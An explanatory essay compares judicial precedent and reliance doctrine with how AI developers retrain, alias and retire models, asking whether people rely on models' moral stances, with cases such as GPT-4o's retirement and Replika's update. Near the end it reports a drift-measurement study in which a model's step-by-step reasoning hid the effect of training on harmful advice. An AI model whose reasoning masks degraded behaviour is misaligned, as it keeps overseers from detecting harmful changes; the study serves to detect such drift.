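# Judicial precedent and reliance compared with frequent retraining of AI models

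## How courts stand by their rulings and how AI models are replaced

Judicial precedent is the practice of treating earlier court decisions as reasons, often binding ones, to decide similar cases the same way. It is a defining feature of common-law systems such as those of England and the United States. In civil-law systems such as France's, judges work mainly from codes and statutes and owe earlier rulings less formal deference, although lower courts tend to follow the highest ones in practice. Courts that follow precedent tend to keep their rulings, so people can plan around them. A firm can draft a contract, or a couple can settle their property, assuming that today's rule will still apply when it matters.

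Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also answer moral questions. Their developers replace them every few months, and a new version may answer the same question differently. A court or a model can take a moral stance before most of the public holds it. Such a stance is a *moral lead*, and its effect may depend on how long the court or the model's successors maintain it.

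### Precedent and the judge who disagrees

A precedent begins as an ordinary dispute, in which a court decides for one party and publishes its reasons. Lawyers separate the holding, which is the part of those reasons that the result depends on, from remarks the judge made in passing. Only the holding binds later courts. When the same point comes up again, a later court can apply the holding, or it can *distinguish* the earlier case by finding a difference that takes the new dispute outside it. A court with the power to do so can also *overrule* the earlier decision by openly declaring that it no longer holds. *Stare decisis*, from a Latin maxim about standing by the thing decided, is the practice of following precedent even when the present judges would have decided otherwise.

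Under vertical stare decisis, a US federal court of appeals must follow the Supreme Court's rulings whether or not it agrees with them. Horizontal stare decisis, a court's adherence to its own past decisions, is looser. *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* (Murrill, 2018), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the Supreme Court keeps to its earlier rulings unless it finds a "special justification", or at least "strong grounds", for overruling them. The horizontal duty is the one to compare with AI models because it concerns a decision-maker that keeps to its earlier position when no superior requires it to.

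Following a precedent is different from agreeing with it. Suppose a court has ruled that landlords must return deposits within thirty days, and another tenant now brings the same claim. A judge who thinks thirty days is right would reach that answer without the earlier case. The precedent makes a difference only if she thinks the rule is wrong and applies it anyway. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer built his account of precedent on this point. In *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, Schauer (2007) distinguishes argument by analogy, in which a judge uses an earlier case because she finds it similar and instructive, from precedent in the strict sense, which constrains her even if she finds it neither.

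Philosophers of law say that such a precedent gives a *content-independent* reason. Edmundson (2008), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, explains that the judge appeals to the earlier decision without regard to how persuasive its reasoning would be if no court had adopted it. Michael Stokes Paulsen, a critic of the doctrine whom Fallon (2001) quotes, likewise says its essence is following rulings that the present court would otherwise call wrong.

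How far a court must accept rulings it thinks are wrong depends on what following a precedent means, which is disputed. Larry Alexander's encyclopedia entry *Stare Decisis (Update)* (2000) describes three models. In the weakest, the court decides as it thinks best today but takes account of the effects of earlier decisions, such as the plans people made because of them. In a stricter model, the court must construct a principle that would produce the results of the earlier cases and apply it even when the judges think the outcome is mistaken. In the strictest, the rules that earlier courts laid down in their opinions bind later courts much as a statute would. Alexander adds that if a court may overrule whenever it disagrees, the stricter models reduce to the weakest, which is in substance Schauer's point.

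Schauer had also written, in a 1987 article, that "Today is not only yesterday's tomorrow; it is also tomorrow's yesterday". *Stare Decisis and the Rule of Law* (Waldron, 2012) takes this passage as its starting point. A judge who decides a case today also sets a precedent for later judges. People have a similar concern in ordinary life when they hesitate over a small favour for fear of setting a precedent.

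### Why have the practice, and why uphold a given ruling

The doctrine has drawbacks, and Waldron insists that it needs a justification. A litigant who would have won on the merits loses because of a case he took no part in. If the old ruling was bad, society may lose too. Lawyers and judges also spend great effort finding the relevant precedents and arguing over what they mean, when they could have spent it settling the dispute.

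The legal scholar Nina Varsava reports two layers of Waldron's answer. Varsava (2023), in *Precedent, Reliance, and Dobbs*, begins with the reasons for having stare decisis. The practice makes law stable and predictable, which matters on her account only because it lets people form reasonable expectations about their future rights and duties, and so plan their lives with some confidence. She draws on Joseph Raz, for whom respecting human dignity includes treating people as capable of planning their future. A legal system that keeps changing makes such planning pointless.

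In the other layer of her argument, Varsava asks why courts in a legal system that already follows precedent should uphold a particular ruling. All the earlier reasons still apply, and she adds unfair surprise. Courts have followed precedent for generations and publicly praised the practice, which has led people to count on it. A court that then overturns a ruling disappoints expectations it helped create. In a system without stare decisis, the loser might be just as badly off but would have no comparable complaint, because nobody had encouraged her to expect constancy.

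The layers depend on each other. If courts overrule too often or too lightly, people can no longer reasonably expect constancy, the complaint of unfair surprise loses its basis, and eventually there is no practice of precedent left to defend. Waldron makes this point, and Varsava repeats it.

Waldron's own scheme is richer than the two-layer version, and it gives predictability a smaller part. His article rests the case on four principles:

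- *Constancy*: courts should not lightly overturn such precedents as there are.
- *Generality*: a judge must base her decision on a general norm, and not leave it as a one-off.
- *Institutional responsibility*: later judges must not give the lie to the norm on which an earlier judge relied.
- *Fidelity to law*: the judge who makes the precedent must first try to work out what existing law implies for the case.

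Constancy is the principle closest to the everyday idea of precedent, but Waldron points out that it cannot justify the practice alone, because it presupposes that precedents already exist. The principle of generality explains how they arise, since a judge who decides under a general norm, rather than merely picking a winner, produces something that can govern the next case. Waldron describes the resulting argument as strong but not absolute, which leaves room for overruling.

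### What the US Supreme Court weighs before overruling

The Supreme Court has said repeatedly that stare decisis is "not an inexorable command". The doctrine is weakest in constitutional cases because Congress can rewrite a statute the Court has misread, but only a constitutional amendment or the Court itself can correct a misreading of the Constitution.

No fixed list of grounds for overruling exists. Murrill found five factors in the Court's practice up to 2018. The majority in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which overruled the precedents protecting a right to abortion, also used five, and Hoyer (2026), in *On Constitutional Stare Decisis*, goes through them one by one, but they are not quite the same five. The publisher's headnotes to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) give four. Taken together, and with one addition from a separate opinion by Justice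 Kavanaugh in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the factors are these:

- *Quality of reasoning*: did the earlier decision have a sound basis in text, history or precedent?
- *Workability*: can lower courts apply its rule consistently and predictably?
- *Fit with other law*: does it clash with related decisions or distort other doctrines?
- *Reliance*: what would people, firms or governments lose who have planned around it?
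- *Changed facts*: do judges and society now understand the underlying facts differently?
- *Nature of the error*: how much damage does the mistake do, for instance by taking a question away from voters?
- *Age*: how long has the decision stood?

Reasoning, workability, fit and reliance appear, in some form, on every list. The *Dobbs* majority counted only concrete reliance, a narrowing that Varsava disputes.

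How much these factors constrain judges is disputed. Hoyer thinks they constrain very little, and gives an example from traffic law. A rule that tells people to "drive reasonably" leaves almost everything to the driver's judgment. Telling drivers to consider the weather, visibility, traffic and road condition hardly helps, because it does not settle how much each should count. *The Thrust and Parry of Stare Decisis in the Roberts Court* (2023), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, lists pairs of opposing arguments that justices make as a result. One justice calls a flexible rule unworkable, while another praises the same flexibility for allowing fine distinctions. Justices can likewise say that an old precedent is out of date or that it has stood the test of time. Gentithes argues in *Janus-Faced Judging* that the Court has gone further and no longer requires a special, practical reason, beyond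 poor reasoning, to overrule a precedent.

The history of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* gives a concrete example of these complaints. In that 1935 decision the Court upheld a law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020, Chief Justice Roberts avoided overruling it by describing it as an exception for expert agencies led by a group, which did not cover an agency with a single director. The *Harvard Law Review* note objects that the 1935 opinion never mentioned groups. On 29 June 2026, the Court overruled the decision in *Slaughter*. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, the majority found that every factor favoured doing so. *A President Unbound*, a commentary from the *California Law Review*, complains that the Court gave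 stare decisis little weight, if any. The two descriptions are compatible. Hoyer's criticism roughly predicts that judges who already think a decision wrong will find that every factor favours overruling it.

According to the note in the *Harvard Law Review*, precedent still settles many cases that fall squarely within it, and the evidence tends to refute the idea that the present Court overrules more readily than earlier ones did. The doctrine also shapes how a change happens. A majority that overrules a precedent has to say so and give its reasons in a published opinion, and dissenting justices can respond in the same document, as three did in *Slaughter*. But courts also have quieter methods, such as narrowing a precedent until little of it remains, as the Court appears to have done in *Seila Law*.

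### The House of Lords ties its hands, then loosens them

Courts choose how firmly to bind themselves to their past decisions. In *London Tramways v London County Council* (1898), the House of Lords, the United Kingdom's highest court until 2009, took the position that it had to follow all its own rulings, and that correcting a wrong one required an Act of Parliament. It kept this rule for 68 years. Alexander reports that nobody in American constitutional debate defends a rule under which even the Supreme Court could never overrule itself.

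On 26 July 1966 the House of Lords ended the rule that it was bound by its own past decisions, without any new legislation. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, announced the change on behalf of himself and the other law lords in what is now known as the Practice Statement. They said that precedent gives people some certainty on which to rely in their affairs, but that following it too rigidly can cause injustice in a particular case and hold back the proper development of the law. They would therefore treat their former decisions as "normally binding" and depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They also undertook to keep in mind the danger of upsetting contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements after the fact, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. Lower courts remained as bound by precedent as before.

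The law lords used the Practice Statement sparingly, invoking it explicitly in 21 cases between 1966 and 2009, when the new UK Supreme Court took over their work and kept the Statement. But in *R v Shivpuri* (1986) they overruled a decision on criminal attempts that was only one year old. Lord Bridge, who had been in the majority in the earlier case, called the Statement an "effective abandonment of our pretension to infallibility".

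In *Knuller v DPP* (1973), by contrast, Lord Reid declined to overrule *Shaw v DPP*, an earlier case in which he had dissented. He still thought *Shaw* wrong, but he let it stand for the sake of certainty. Like the judge in Schauer's account, he followed a precedent with which he disagreed, but he did so by choice, since the Practice Statement gave him the power to help overrule it.

### Where an AI model's stance comes from

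An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that it uses to predict what text should follow the text it is given. It has no equivalent of law reports. Its *stance* on a moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, is the position its answers tend to take. Several stages of the developer's work shape that stance.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that its predictions improve. The text includes vegetarian tracts, farming manuals and many arguments between strangers, and the model absorbs patterns from all of them. At this point it has no settled answer about eating meat. It will tend to continue whatever text it is given, whether that is the opening of a vegetarian essay or of a barbecue column.

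Later training turns this raw predictor into an assistant with steadier habits. The developer first trains the model to imitate sample answers written by people. The model then produces several answers to the same question, human raters or another AI model pick the best, and further training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. If the raters prefer replies that lay out several views on meat-eating to replies that condemn it, the model will learn to lay out several views. This can happen without anyone adopting a policy on meat, because a general preference for cautious or blunt answers can change the model's moral stance.

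Some developers publish a *model specification*, a statement of how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Such a document might list honesty as a goal, or restraint on questions where reasonable people disagree. Publishing it does not change a model's weights, so the developer has to train the model to follow it, for example by having raters apply it to the model's responses. Even then, the model may not fully follow the text. The developer can also revise the text.

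A provider can also change a model's answers without retraining it by editing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions placed before the user's first message. Adding an instruction not to volunteer moral opinions could change the answer about meat the same day for every user of that product. Businesses that build on a model write their own system prompts, so the same version can take one position in a tutoring app and another in a general chatbot.

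A model's reply also depends on the user's wording, and most products add some randomness to the choice of words. Two people may get different replies to the same question on the same afternoon. A single reply is poor evidence of a model's stance, so researchers look for a tendency across repeated and reworded questions.

None of these stages requires the model to consult its predecessor's answer and determine whether there is good enough reason to depart from it. A stance may well survive anyway, because developers can reuse training data, carry a specification over from one version to the next, and sometimes train a new model on the output of an older one. But a new version that gives the old answer resembles the judge who happens to agree with the thirty-day rule. Its training led to that answer, and the earlier version's position did not count as a reason for it. An answer in a chat also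 doesn't settle a general norm of the kind Waldron asks of a judge, because it is a reply to one person and the next conversation starts afresh.

### What happens at a release

Providers differ in the details, but the replacement of a model usually goes through the following steps.

1. The developer trains a new version, either by training an existing model further or by starting again from pretraining, and tests it.
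2. The provider releases it. Software developers, who reach the model through a programming interface, can often call a *snapshot*, a fixed version with a dated name.
3. The provider points the *alias* at the new version. An alias is a general model name that stays the same while the version behind it changes. A program that calls the alias starts receiving the new version's answers, though nobody has touched the program. In a chat app the provider does much the same by changing the default model.
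4. The provider sets a retirement date for the old version. After that date requests to the old snapshot fail, and anyone who still depends on it has to move.

A hospital that builds an advice tool on a dated snapshot can keep its answers fairly steady until step 4, but if it uses an alias instead, the change reaches its patients at step 3. Most ordinary users of a chat app are like the hospital using an alias, and few would think to ask which version they are talking to.

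Open-weight models are an exception because their developers publish the weights. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it after the developer releases a successor, as long as they have the hardware. Retiring a closed model is more final than overruling a decision. An overruled decision stays in the law reports, where people can still read it alongside the opinion that overruled it. The public can no longer query a retired closed model, so outsiders can compare its stance with its successor's only if someone recorded its answers before it was retired.

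### The argument in premises

These two practices suggest an argument about moral leads. Its first two premises come from the legal literature, above all Varsava's account of stability and expectation. The third is based on how developers build and replace models. The writers on precedent discussed above are concerned with courts and do not draw the conclusion about AI, which extends their work.

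1. Stare decisis makes a court's rulings durable, because later judges have a reason to stand by them even when they disagree.
2. Durability lets people rely on a ruling and adjust to it: they change their plans, their expectations and, in time, their sense of what is normal.
3. Nothing similar holds an AI model to its earlier stance. A new version may keep the stance or drop it, and its developer owes the old answer no deference.
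4. A model's moral lead is therefore less credible than a court's, harder for the public to adjust to, and shorter-lived.

The conclusion contains three claims, and any one of them can be true without the others. The first is about credibility, or whether people take the stance seriously as a guide to what is right. The second is about adjustment, or what people do in response, and the third is about lifespan, or how long the stance survives in the models people use. For example, a stance could last for years through reused training data alone without persuading anyone. It could also change some minds before disappearing at the next release.

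## Reliance on court rulings and on AI models

Whether a durable ruling helps people adjust depends on what lawyers call reliance, which means planning around a rule as well as expecting it to be applied. A tenant who has read that landlords must return deposits within thirty days expects her money by the end of the month. She relies on the rule if she signs for a new flat that she can afford only once the old deposit comes back. If a court then drops the rule, she is left with a lease she cannot pay for. Her *reliance interest* is what she stands to lose because she planned around the rule.

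A court's decision can harm people who have no reliance interest. Varsava gives the example of a court that decides an environmental dispute in favour of business. People nearby will breathe dirtier air, and the court may weigh that harm. But they have a reliance interest only if an earlier ruling had recognised a right to the cleaner air. In that case, they can also complain that the court led them to count on cleaner air and then took it away.

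Scholars disagree about when an expectation becomes reliance. Earl Maltz, whom Varsava discusses, looks for a decision that the person would have made differently without the precedent. Amar adds that the person must end up worse off than if the court had never made the earlier ruling. Suppose a ruling exempts mail-order sales from a tax, and a firm spends $2 million on a warehouse that makes sense only under the exemption. If the court later ends the exemption and the warehouse's value falls to $500,000, the firm is $1.5 million worse off than if the exemption had never existed. A rival that had only hoped to build a warehouse has lost nothing under Amar's test.

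Varsava thinks the test leaves out too much. She adapts an English case from 1997 in which prison officials told a new prisoner that he would qualify for home leave after serving a third of his sentence if he behaved well. Suppose he would have behaved well anyway. He spends the time imagining his leave, and when he applies, the officials tell him that the policy has changed. He is no worse off than if nobody had mentioned home leave, yet the officials seem to have wronged him by leading him to form plans and then making them impossible.

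### Kinds of reliance

The warehouse owner's reliance is *concrete*. The US Supreme Court has long treated the case for keeping a precedent as strongest where it concerns property and contracts, and weakest where it concerns rules of procedure and evidence, because few people arrange their affairs around those rules. Even with concrete reliance, courts may have to guess whether anyone relied on the precedent. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), a dispute over patent royalties, the Court did not know whether firms had written contracts around the old rule, but Justice Kagan wrote that a reasonable possibility that they had was enough to count in the precedent's favour.

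*Intangible* reliance, like the prisoner's, consists of expectations that people have built into their plans and their sense of themselves, even if they have not spent or lost anything measurable.

Varsava distinguishes two meanings of *societal* reliance. One is many people's individual reliance added together. The other is reliance on a shared good, such as equality between the sexes, which one person cannot enjoy unless most others do. The Court has sometimes given weight to societal reliance. In *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972) it kept baseball's exemption from antitrust law, and Varsava reads the opinion as partly a concern for millions of fans who expected the game to go on as before. In *Dickerson v. United States* (2000) it upheld the rule that police must tell suspects their rights, partly because the warnings had become part of the national culture.

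*Systemic* reliance concerns related rulings. When a court overrules one precedent, people may start to doubt others with a similar basis. The majority in *Dobbs*, the 2022 abortion decision, wrote that its ruling affected no other right. According to Varsava, well-informed observers still began to question the precedents on contraception and same-sex marriage.

Officials also rely on court rulings. In *Reliance Interests in Statutory and Constitutional Interpretation*, William Eskridge (2023) identifies public reliance alongside private and societal reliance. Legislators draft new statutes and agencies build their procedures on the assumption that courts will keep reading existing statutes the same way.

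### Casey and Dobbs

The Supreme Court's sharpest disagreement about reliance concerns *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised the right to abortion. When the Court considered overruling it in 1992, five justices counted reliance as a reason not to. They first acknowledged, as the best argument against their view, that people rarely plan an abortion far in advance and could change their behaviour almost at once if a state banned it. This suggests that hardly anyone had relied on *Roe* in the way a firm relies on contract law.

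According to the summary of the decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the justices thought this argument defined reliance too narrowly, because it covered only particular sexual acts. They replied that for two decades people had organised relationships, and made choices that defined their place in society, knowing that abortion was available if contraception failed. Control over reproduction had also helped women to take an equal part in economic and social life. The justices accepted that nobody could measure this effect exactly, but did not think this was a reason to ignore it.

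Thirty years after *Casey*, the *Dobbs* majority rejected that decision's broader view of reliance, describing it as novel. Justice Alito's opinion, which four other justices joined, counted only concrete reliance, which arises where people must plan ahead with great precision. It also said that courts have no good way to assess how abortion rights had affected society and women's lives, a question on which the parties' supporters had filed conflicting briefs.

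Varsava disputes each step. She argues that some people had relied on *Roe* even under the narrow definition of reliance. The earlier cases protected abortion until about the twenty-fourth week, so anyone at an earlier stage of pregnancy on the day of the decision might have conceived while counting on that protection. Several states had bans ready to take effect as soon as *Roe* was overruled. The majority wrote that people could take "virtually immediate" account of a change, and in Varsava's view, it passed over these pregnant people with the word "virtually".

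Varsava also denies that *Casey* was a novelty, citing the baseball and police-warning cases. The Court does not measure commercial reliance either; in *Kimble*, it gave firms the benefit of the doubt. Many people who never had an abortion had still planned on being able to have one, much as a policyholder relies on insurance she never claims. Their reliance was hard to calculate partly because it was so widespread, and she finds it perverse that the Court therefore gave it no weight.

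*Tangibility and Tainted Reliance in Dobbs*, a response to Varsava in the *Harvard Law Review*'s online forum, largely agrees with her but questions the vocabulary that both sides use. Courts use the word "tangible" inconsistently. When they decide who may bring a federal lawsuit, they treat a loss of money as the most obvious tangible harm, but in negligence law they often call a purely financial loss "intangible" and refuse compensation. Property and contract rights are also less concrete than *Dobbs* assumed. If Dan breaks a promise to sell Paul a share for $1,000, and Jeff immediately offers Paul the same share for $20, Dan has violated Paul's contract right even though the breach leaves Paul better off. The response concludes that judges call an interest tangible when they have already decided that the law should protect it.

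The response also considers why the *Dobbs* majority did not want to protect this reliance interest. It takes seriously the worry that judges are poor observers of society, but treats it as a reason to be cautious about the size of the interest, not to set it at zero. It suggests a better explanation, that the majority thought people had been wrong to rely on *Roe*. The response calls this kind of reliance *tainted*. For example, segregationists relied on *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed racial segregation, and few people would accept their reliance as a reason to keep it.

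Taint is a particular problem for moral leads, which neither Varsava nor the response discusses. Because a moral lead is ahead of public opinion, some people will think it immoral and see reliance on it as tainted from the start. A court can hardly protect the people who followed its lead without first deciding that they were entitled to follow it, and the public is divided on that question.

### Why protect people who did not hedge?

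The *Dobbs* dispute rests on the assumption that courts should protect at least some reliance. In *Precedent and Reliance*, Kozel (2013) asks why they should protect any. The Supreme Court says openly that it may overrule its own decisions, so anyone who plans around a precedent has had fair warning that it may not last. In a 1991 opinion, the Court counted 33 constitutional decisions that it had overruled, wholly or partly, in the previous twenty terms.

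Kozel illustrates the argument with two people. X tells Y what she intends to do later, but she warns that she may change her mind, makes no promise, and describes times when she changed it before. A sensible Y will prepare for that possibility. If X then does something else and Y has taken precautions, compensation would give him a windfall. If he took none, it would reward his carelessness or a failed gamble. Worse, when a court keeps a bad precedent to protect people like Y, everyone else must keep living under a bad rule.

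The obvious replies appeal to fairness, and Kozel finds each of them too narrow to justify a general policy:

- Some people cannot avoid relying. A citizen who doubts the rulings that allow paper money will still have to use it. But a company that arranges its business around a favourable tax ruling has chosen to do so.
- Nobody can predict exactly which precedents will fall. But people take precautions against storms and currency crises without being able to predict those either, and some precedents are plainly shakier than others.
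- Nobody sells insurance against overruling. But people can still limit how much they stake on a favourable decision.
- People judge risks badly. That may justify protecting some of them, though hardly large companies with legal departments.
- Perhaps a government must honour reliance on its laws whatever disclaimers it issues. But courts do not treat reliance as a right of that kind, since they allow other considerations to outweigh it.

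He is also unconvinced that protecting reliance is worthwhile because it encourages investment, since society sometimes gains when people hold back from investing under a rule that should be abandoned.

Varsava answers with her point about unfair surprise. Courts have invited reliance by professing stare decisis, so they owe something to the people who rely on them. She compares precedents to promises. People are justified in counting on a promise even though they know promises are sometimes broken, especially when the person promising has power over them. Legislatures are different because they never undertake to keep last year's statutes, and voters expect a new majority to change the law. In *Casey* the Court went further than usual and spoke of a "promise of constancy".

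Kozel does not accept the comparison with promises. He points out that *Casey*'s phrase applied only to exceptional cases in which the Court asks the two sides of a national controversy to end their division, and that the Court qualified it even there. But in his own story X reserves the right to change her mind for any reason, while the Supreme Court professes to need a special justification beyond thinking the earlier decision wrong. A fairer version would have X say, "I will do this unless I find a strong reason not to, and merely changing my mind will not count." Y could then reasonably prepare less, and he would have a grievance if X changed course on a whim. That grievance would only give him a claim that X should take his plans into account, which is all Varsava asks of the courts. It is also weaker if, as some critics of the present Court believe, the justices no longer require a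 special justification.

Kozel himself still gives weight to people's expectations, but on different grounds. He would have courts ask how much disruption a change would cause from now on, instead of whether people were right to rely on the precedent in the past. Firms have to learn the new rule and rewrite their contracts, and courts have to settle what the rule means. Society bears this disruption whether or not anyone was prudent. A court can therefore keep a flawed precedent because the disruption of replacing it would outweigh the benefit, without deciding whether Y was careless.

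### GPT-4o, Replika and the courts' own chatbots

No doctrine of reliance applies when a company replaces an AI model, but some questions from the legal debate are still useful: whether people actually arranged anything around the model, whether that was reasonable, whether the provider invited it, and whether the change left them worse off. With AI, it also matters what people relied on. Someone who relies on a ruling relies on the rule it lays down, whereas someone can rely on a chatbot for its tone, its company or its skill at a task and have no interest in its moral views.

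GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, had many devoted users who liked its warm and talkative manner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that users would get plenty of notice if the company ever removed it permanently. OpenAI announced the retirement in late January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks later.

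In *"Please, Don't Kill the Only Model That Still Feels Human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai studied nearly 1,500 social media posts from the protest. Lai found that users resisted mainly because they had built the model into their work or had become attached to it as a companion. The way OpenAI made the change also mattered, because taking away users' choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest in the language of rights.

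Both groups had relied on GPT-4o in a sense that lawyers would recognise. A writer who had spent months fitting her prompts to the model had something like the warehouse owner's concrete reliance. People who had made it part of their daily lives were closer to Varsava's prisoner. It is less clear whether either group had a fair claim against OpenAI. The company was in much the same position as Kozel's X, since AI companies often replace their models publicly. After August 2025, every user who had followed the protest knew that OpenAI could remove GPT-4o suddenly. Altman's assurance invited people to count on a warning before that happened, but it did not promise that the model would stay.

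Lai describes attachment to GPT-4o as a tool and as a companion, but not attachment to its moral stance. Some users may still have relied on its moral views. People who protest in public are not a representative sample of users, and someone who had come to trust the model's advice about a failing marriage might say she missed its warmth. But the best-known protest over the loss of a model is weak evidence that people rely on models' moral stances.

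In February 2023, the maker of Replika, an app that offers AI companions, removed the companions' ability to take part in erotic role play. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, examined the reaction and ran experiments. Many users felt that the update had replaced their companion with somebody else. The more strongly they felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In further experiments, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

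By marketing Replika as a caring companion, the company had invited emotional reliance far more directly than the makers of general chatbots do. After the update, users missed a relationship, and they would presumably have missed it just as much if a technical fault had ended it. The update could also be seen as a change of moral stance, because the companions now refused something they used to allow, but users had not planned their lives around a chatbot's opinion of sexual ethics.

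Courts have begun to rely on AI models too. The Alaska Court System has been developing a chatbot to guide people through probate, the legal process for dealing with a dead person's property. It runs on a commercial model that the court does not train or control. NBC News reported in January 2026 that the developers had removed the chatbot's expressions of sympathy because bereaved testers were tired of hearing them. The team also expected to recheck the chatbot as companies released new models and retired old ones.

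The court relies on the tool for accurate answers about forms and deadlines, and can treat its tone as a setting to adjust. But members of the public see the court's name on the tool and may give its answers some of the trust they give the court. The court has encouraged people for generations to count on its consistency, while the supplier whose answers it passes on has made no such commitment. If a new version starts giving wrong deadlines and a widow misses one as a result, she has a complaint against the court that she would not have against an anonymous website. Her reliance was reasonable and the court invited it, whatever the supplier's terms of service say.

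Reliance on a model's moral stance is easiest to see when the model's job is to make moral judgments. A company might use a model to decide which forum posts count as cruel. It would then hire fewer human moderators, and users would learn what they can say. If the next version applied a different standard of cruelty, the company would have to retrain its staff and reconsider its past decisions. The company and its users would be relying on the model's moral stance even if they didn't admire the model or know that it had moral views.

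### A school builds its course on a model's answers

Suppose a secondary school bases a ten-week ethics course on one AI model's answers. Each week the pupils ask the model a question in class and discuss its answer. When the teacher prepares the course in spring, the model usually answers that eating meat from factory farms is wrong, and it gives much the same reasons each time. She spends 60 hours writing worksheets that critique those reasons. Over the summer, the provider assigns the model name the school uses to a new version. When the pupils ask their question in September, the new version answers that thoughtful people disagree and declines to take a side, so the worksheets respond to an argument the pupils haven't heard.

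The teacher did rely on the model. Without it, she would have spent the 60 hours on a textbook-based course that would still work. If she has to rewrite two-thirds of the worksheets, she has lost 40 hours, which meets even the strict test that Maltz and Amar propose. She also relied on the model's stance rather than its tone. Her worksheets would still work if the new version gave the old answer more coldly, but not if it gave a different answer with the old warmth. Many of GPT-4o's defenders would have been affected by the change in tone instead of the change in answer.

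The update's effect depends on how she designed the course. If her worksheets had asked pupils to find the weakest step in whatever answer the model produced, the update would have hardly affected her. She might even have used both answers in a lesson.

Her reliance is harder to defend as reasonable. Kozel would point out that precautions were easy to take. She could have saved the spring answers and handed them out on paper, or the school could have paid for access to a dated snapshot. Nobody forced her to use a live model in the way that the law forces people to use paper money. In her defence, she may not have known that she was using an alias, though a large education company would have less of an excuse.

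A more basic reason to doubt that people should rely on a model's moral stance as they rely on a court ruling is that the ruling has legal force and the stance does not. While the thirty-day rule stands, the tenant can enforce it even if the judges who made it were mistaken, so it is sensible to plan around a ruling one thinks wrong. But if factory farming was wrong in June, the update to the model's answer about meat did not make it acceptable in September. The school has lost a product that gives the old argument on request, but it can go on teaching the argument, whose merits have not changed.

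Whether the provider invited the teacher's reliance depends on what it told schools. If it sold the model as a classroom aid, it invited them to count on a working product, but hardly on a fixed opinion about meat. AI companies usually present a new version as an improvement on the old one, which is closer to warning users of change than to promising constancy. A published model specification makes the matter less clear. If it said that the model should give its own view on moral questions when asked, the teacher could fairly say that she had relied on the model to give a view, but not that she had relied on it to give a particular one. The provider would extend an invitation like the one Varsava finds in the courts only if it said that its models keep their moral stances unless there is a special reason to change them, and then behaved accordingly.

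The harm to one teacher is small, but it looks larger under Kozel's question about disruption. If 5,000 schools had used similar worksheets and each lost 40 hours to the update, teachers would have lost 200,000 hours in total. The provider would have reason to consider that loss, for instance by giving schools notice, even if every teacher had been careless. It would not have to keep the old answer. If that answer had been that some races were inferior, nobody would think the worksheets were a reason to keep it. Factory farming is harder because people disagree about whether the old answer was a mistake. The provider would have to form a view on that before it could say how much the teachers' reliance should count.

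The pupils may also have relied on the answer. Suppose the school had run a trial of the course in spring, and two pupils gave up meat. The reasons persuaded one of them, and she still has those reasons. The other gave up meat because the model had answered that eating it was wrong, and in September the model no longer gives that answer. His reliance is the closest thing in the example to following a precedent, but an ethics teacher would try to discourage that kind of reliance.

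## How much AI models' moral stances change between versions

The teacher's worksheets failed because the new version answered the question about meat differently from the old one. Researchers testing real models for such changes have found clear differences between some versions but also much continuity. Few of their tests measure a moral stance directly.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

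Suppose a researcher asks one version of a model the same 100 yes-or-no moral questions twice, and 7 answers differ the second time because of randomness in the model's replies. She then asks the next version the same questions, and 12 answers differ from the old version's first set. Only about 5 percentage points of that 12% difference suggest that the update changed the model's moral views, because the old version would have contradicted itself on about 7 questions without any update.

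That 5-point gap could easily be luck if the test had 100 questions, but luck would be an unlikely explanation with 1,000. The gap could also arise in different ways. On a 100-question test, five answers might have gone from always yes to always no. Or the model might have been perfectly steady on 81 questions and, on the other 19, gone from answering yes a quarter of the time to three-quarters of the time. On each of those 19, two answers from the same version would differ 37.5% of the time, for a total of about 7 disagreements, while an old answer and a new one would differ 62.5% of the time, for a total of about 12. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to ask each question many times and compare how often each version answers yes.

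Even without an update, a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% from an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) reports that in the same comparison, two versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of the multiple-choice questions in an opinion survey. If a single version of GPT-3.5 would have varied on no more than 7% of those questions, the update accounts for at least 20 percentage points of the difference.

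Kaplan, of Stanford University, wants researchers to calibrate such tests. His *null test* compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should differ only by noise. He then trains the model on known amounts of bad advice to measure how small a change the test can detect. He also separates the noise that comes from the model from the noise that comes from the second AI model, which grades its answers. If he finds no change, he reports how large a change the test could have missed.

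Kaplan tried the method on two small open-weight models and trained them on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. Rewording questions helped less than adding the same number of new ones would have, because a model's answers to rewordings of one question tend to be correlated. Kaplan therefore counted his 30 questions, each asked in six wordings, as 30 independent questions instead of 180.

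One of the two models can reason step by step before it answers, and this reasoning hid most of the change. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A researcher comparing versions could therefore mistake an effect of reasoning for an effect of retraining if the old version answers at once and the new one reasons first.

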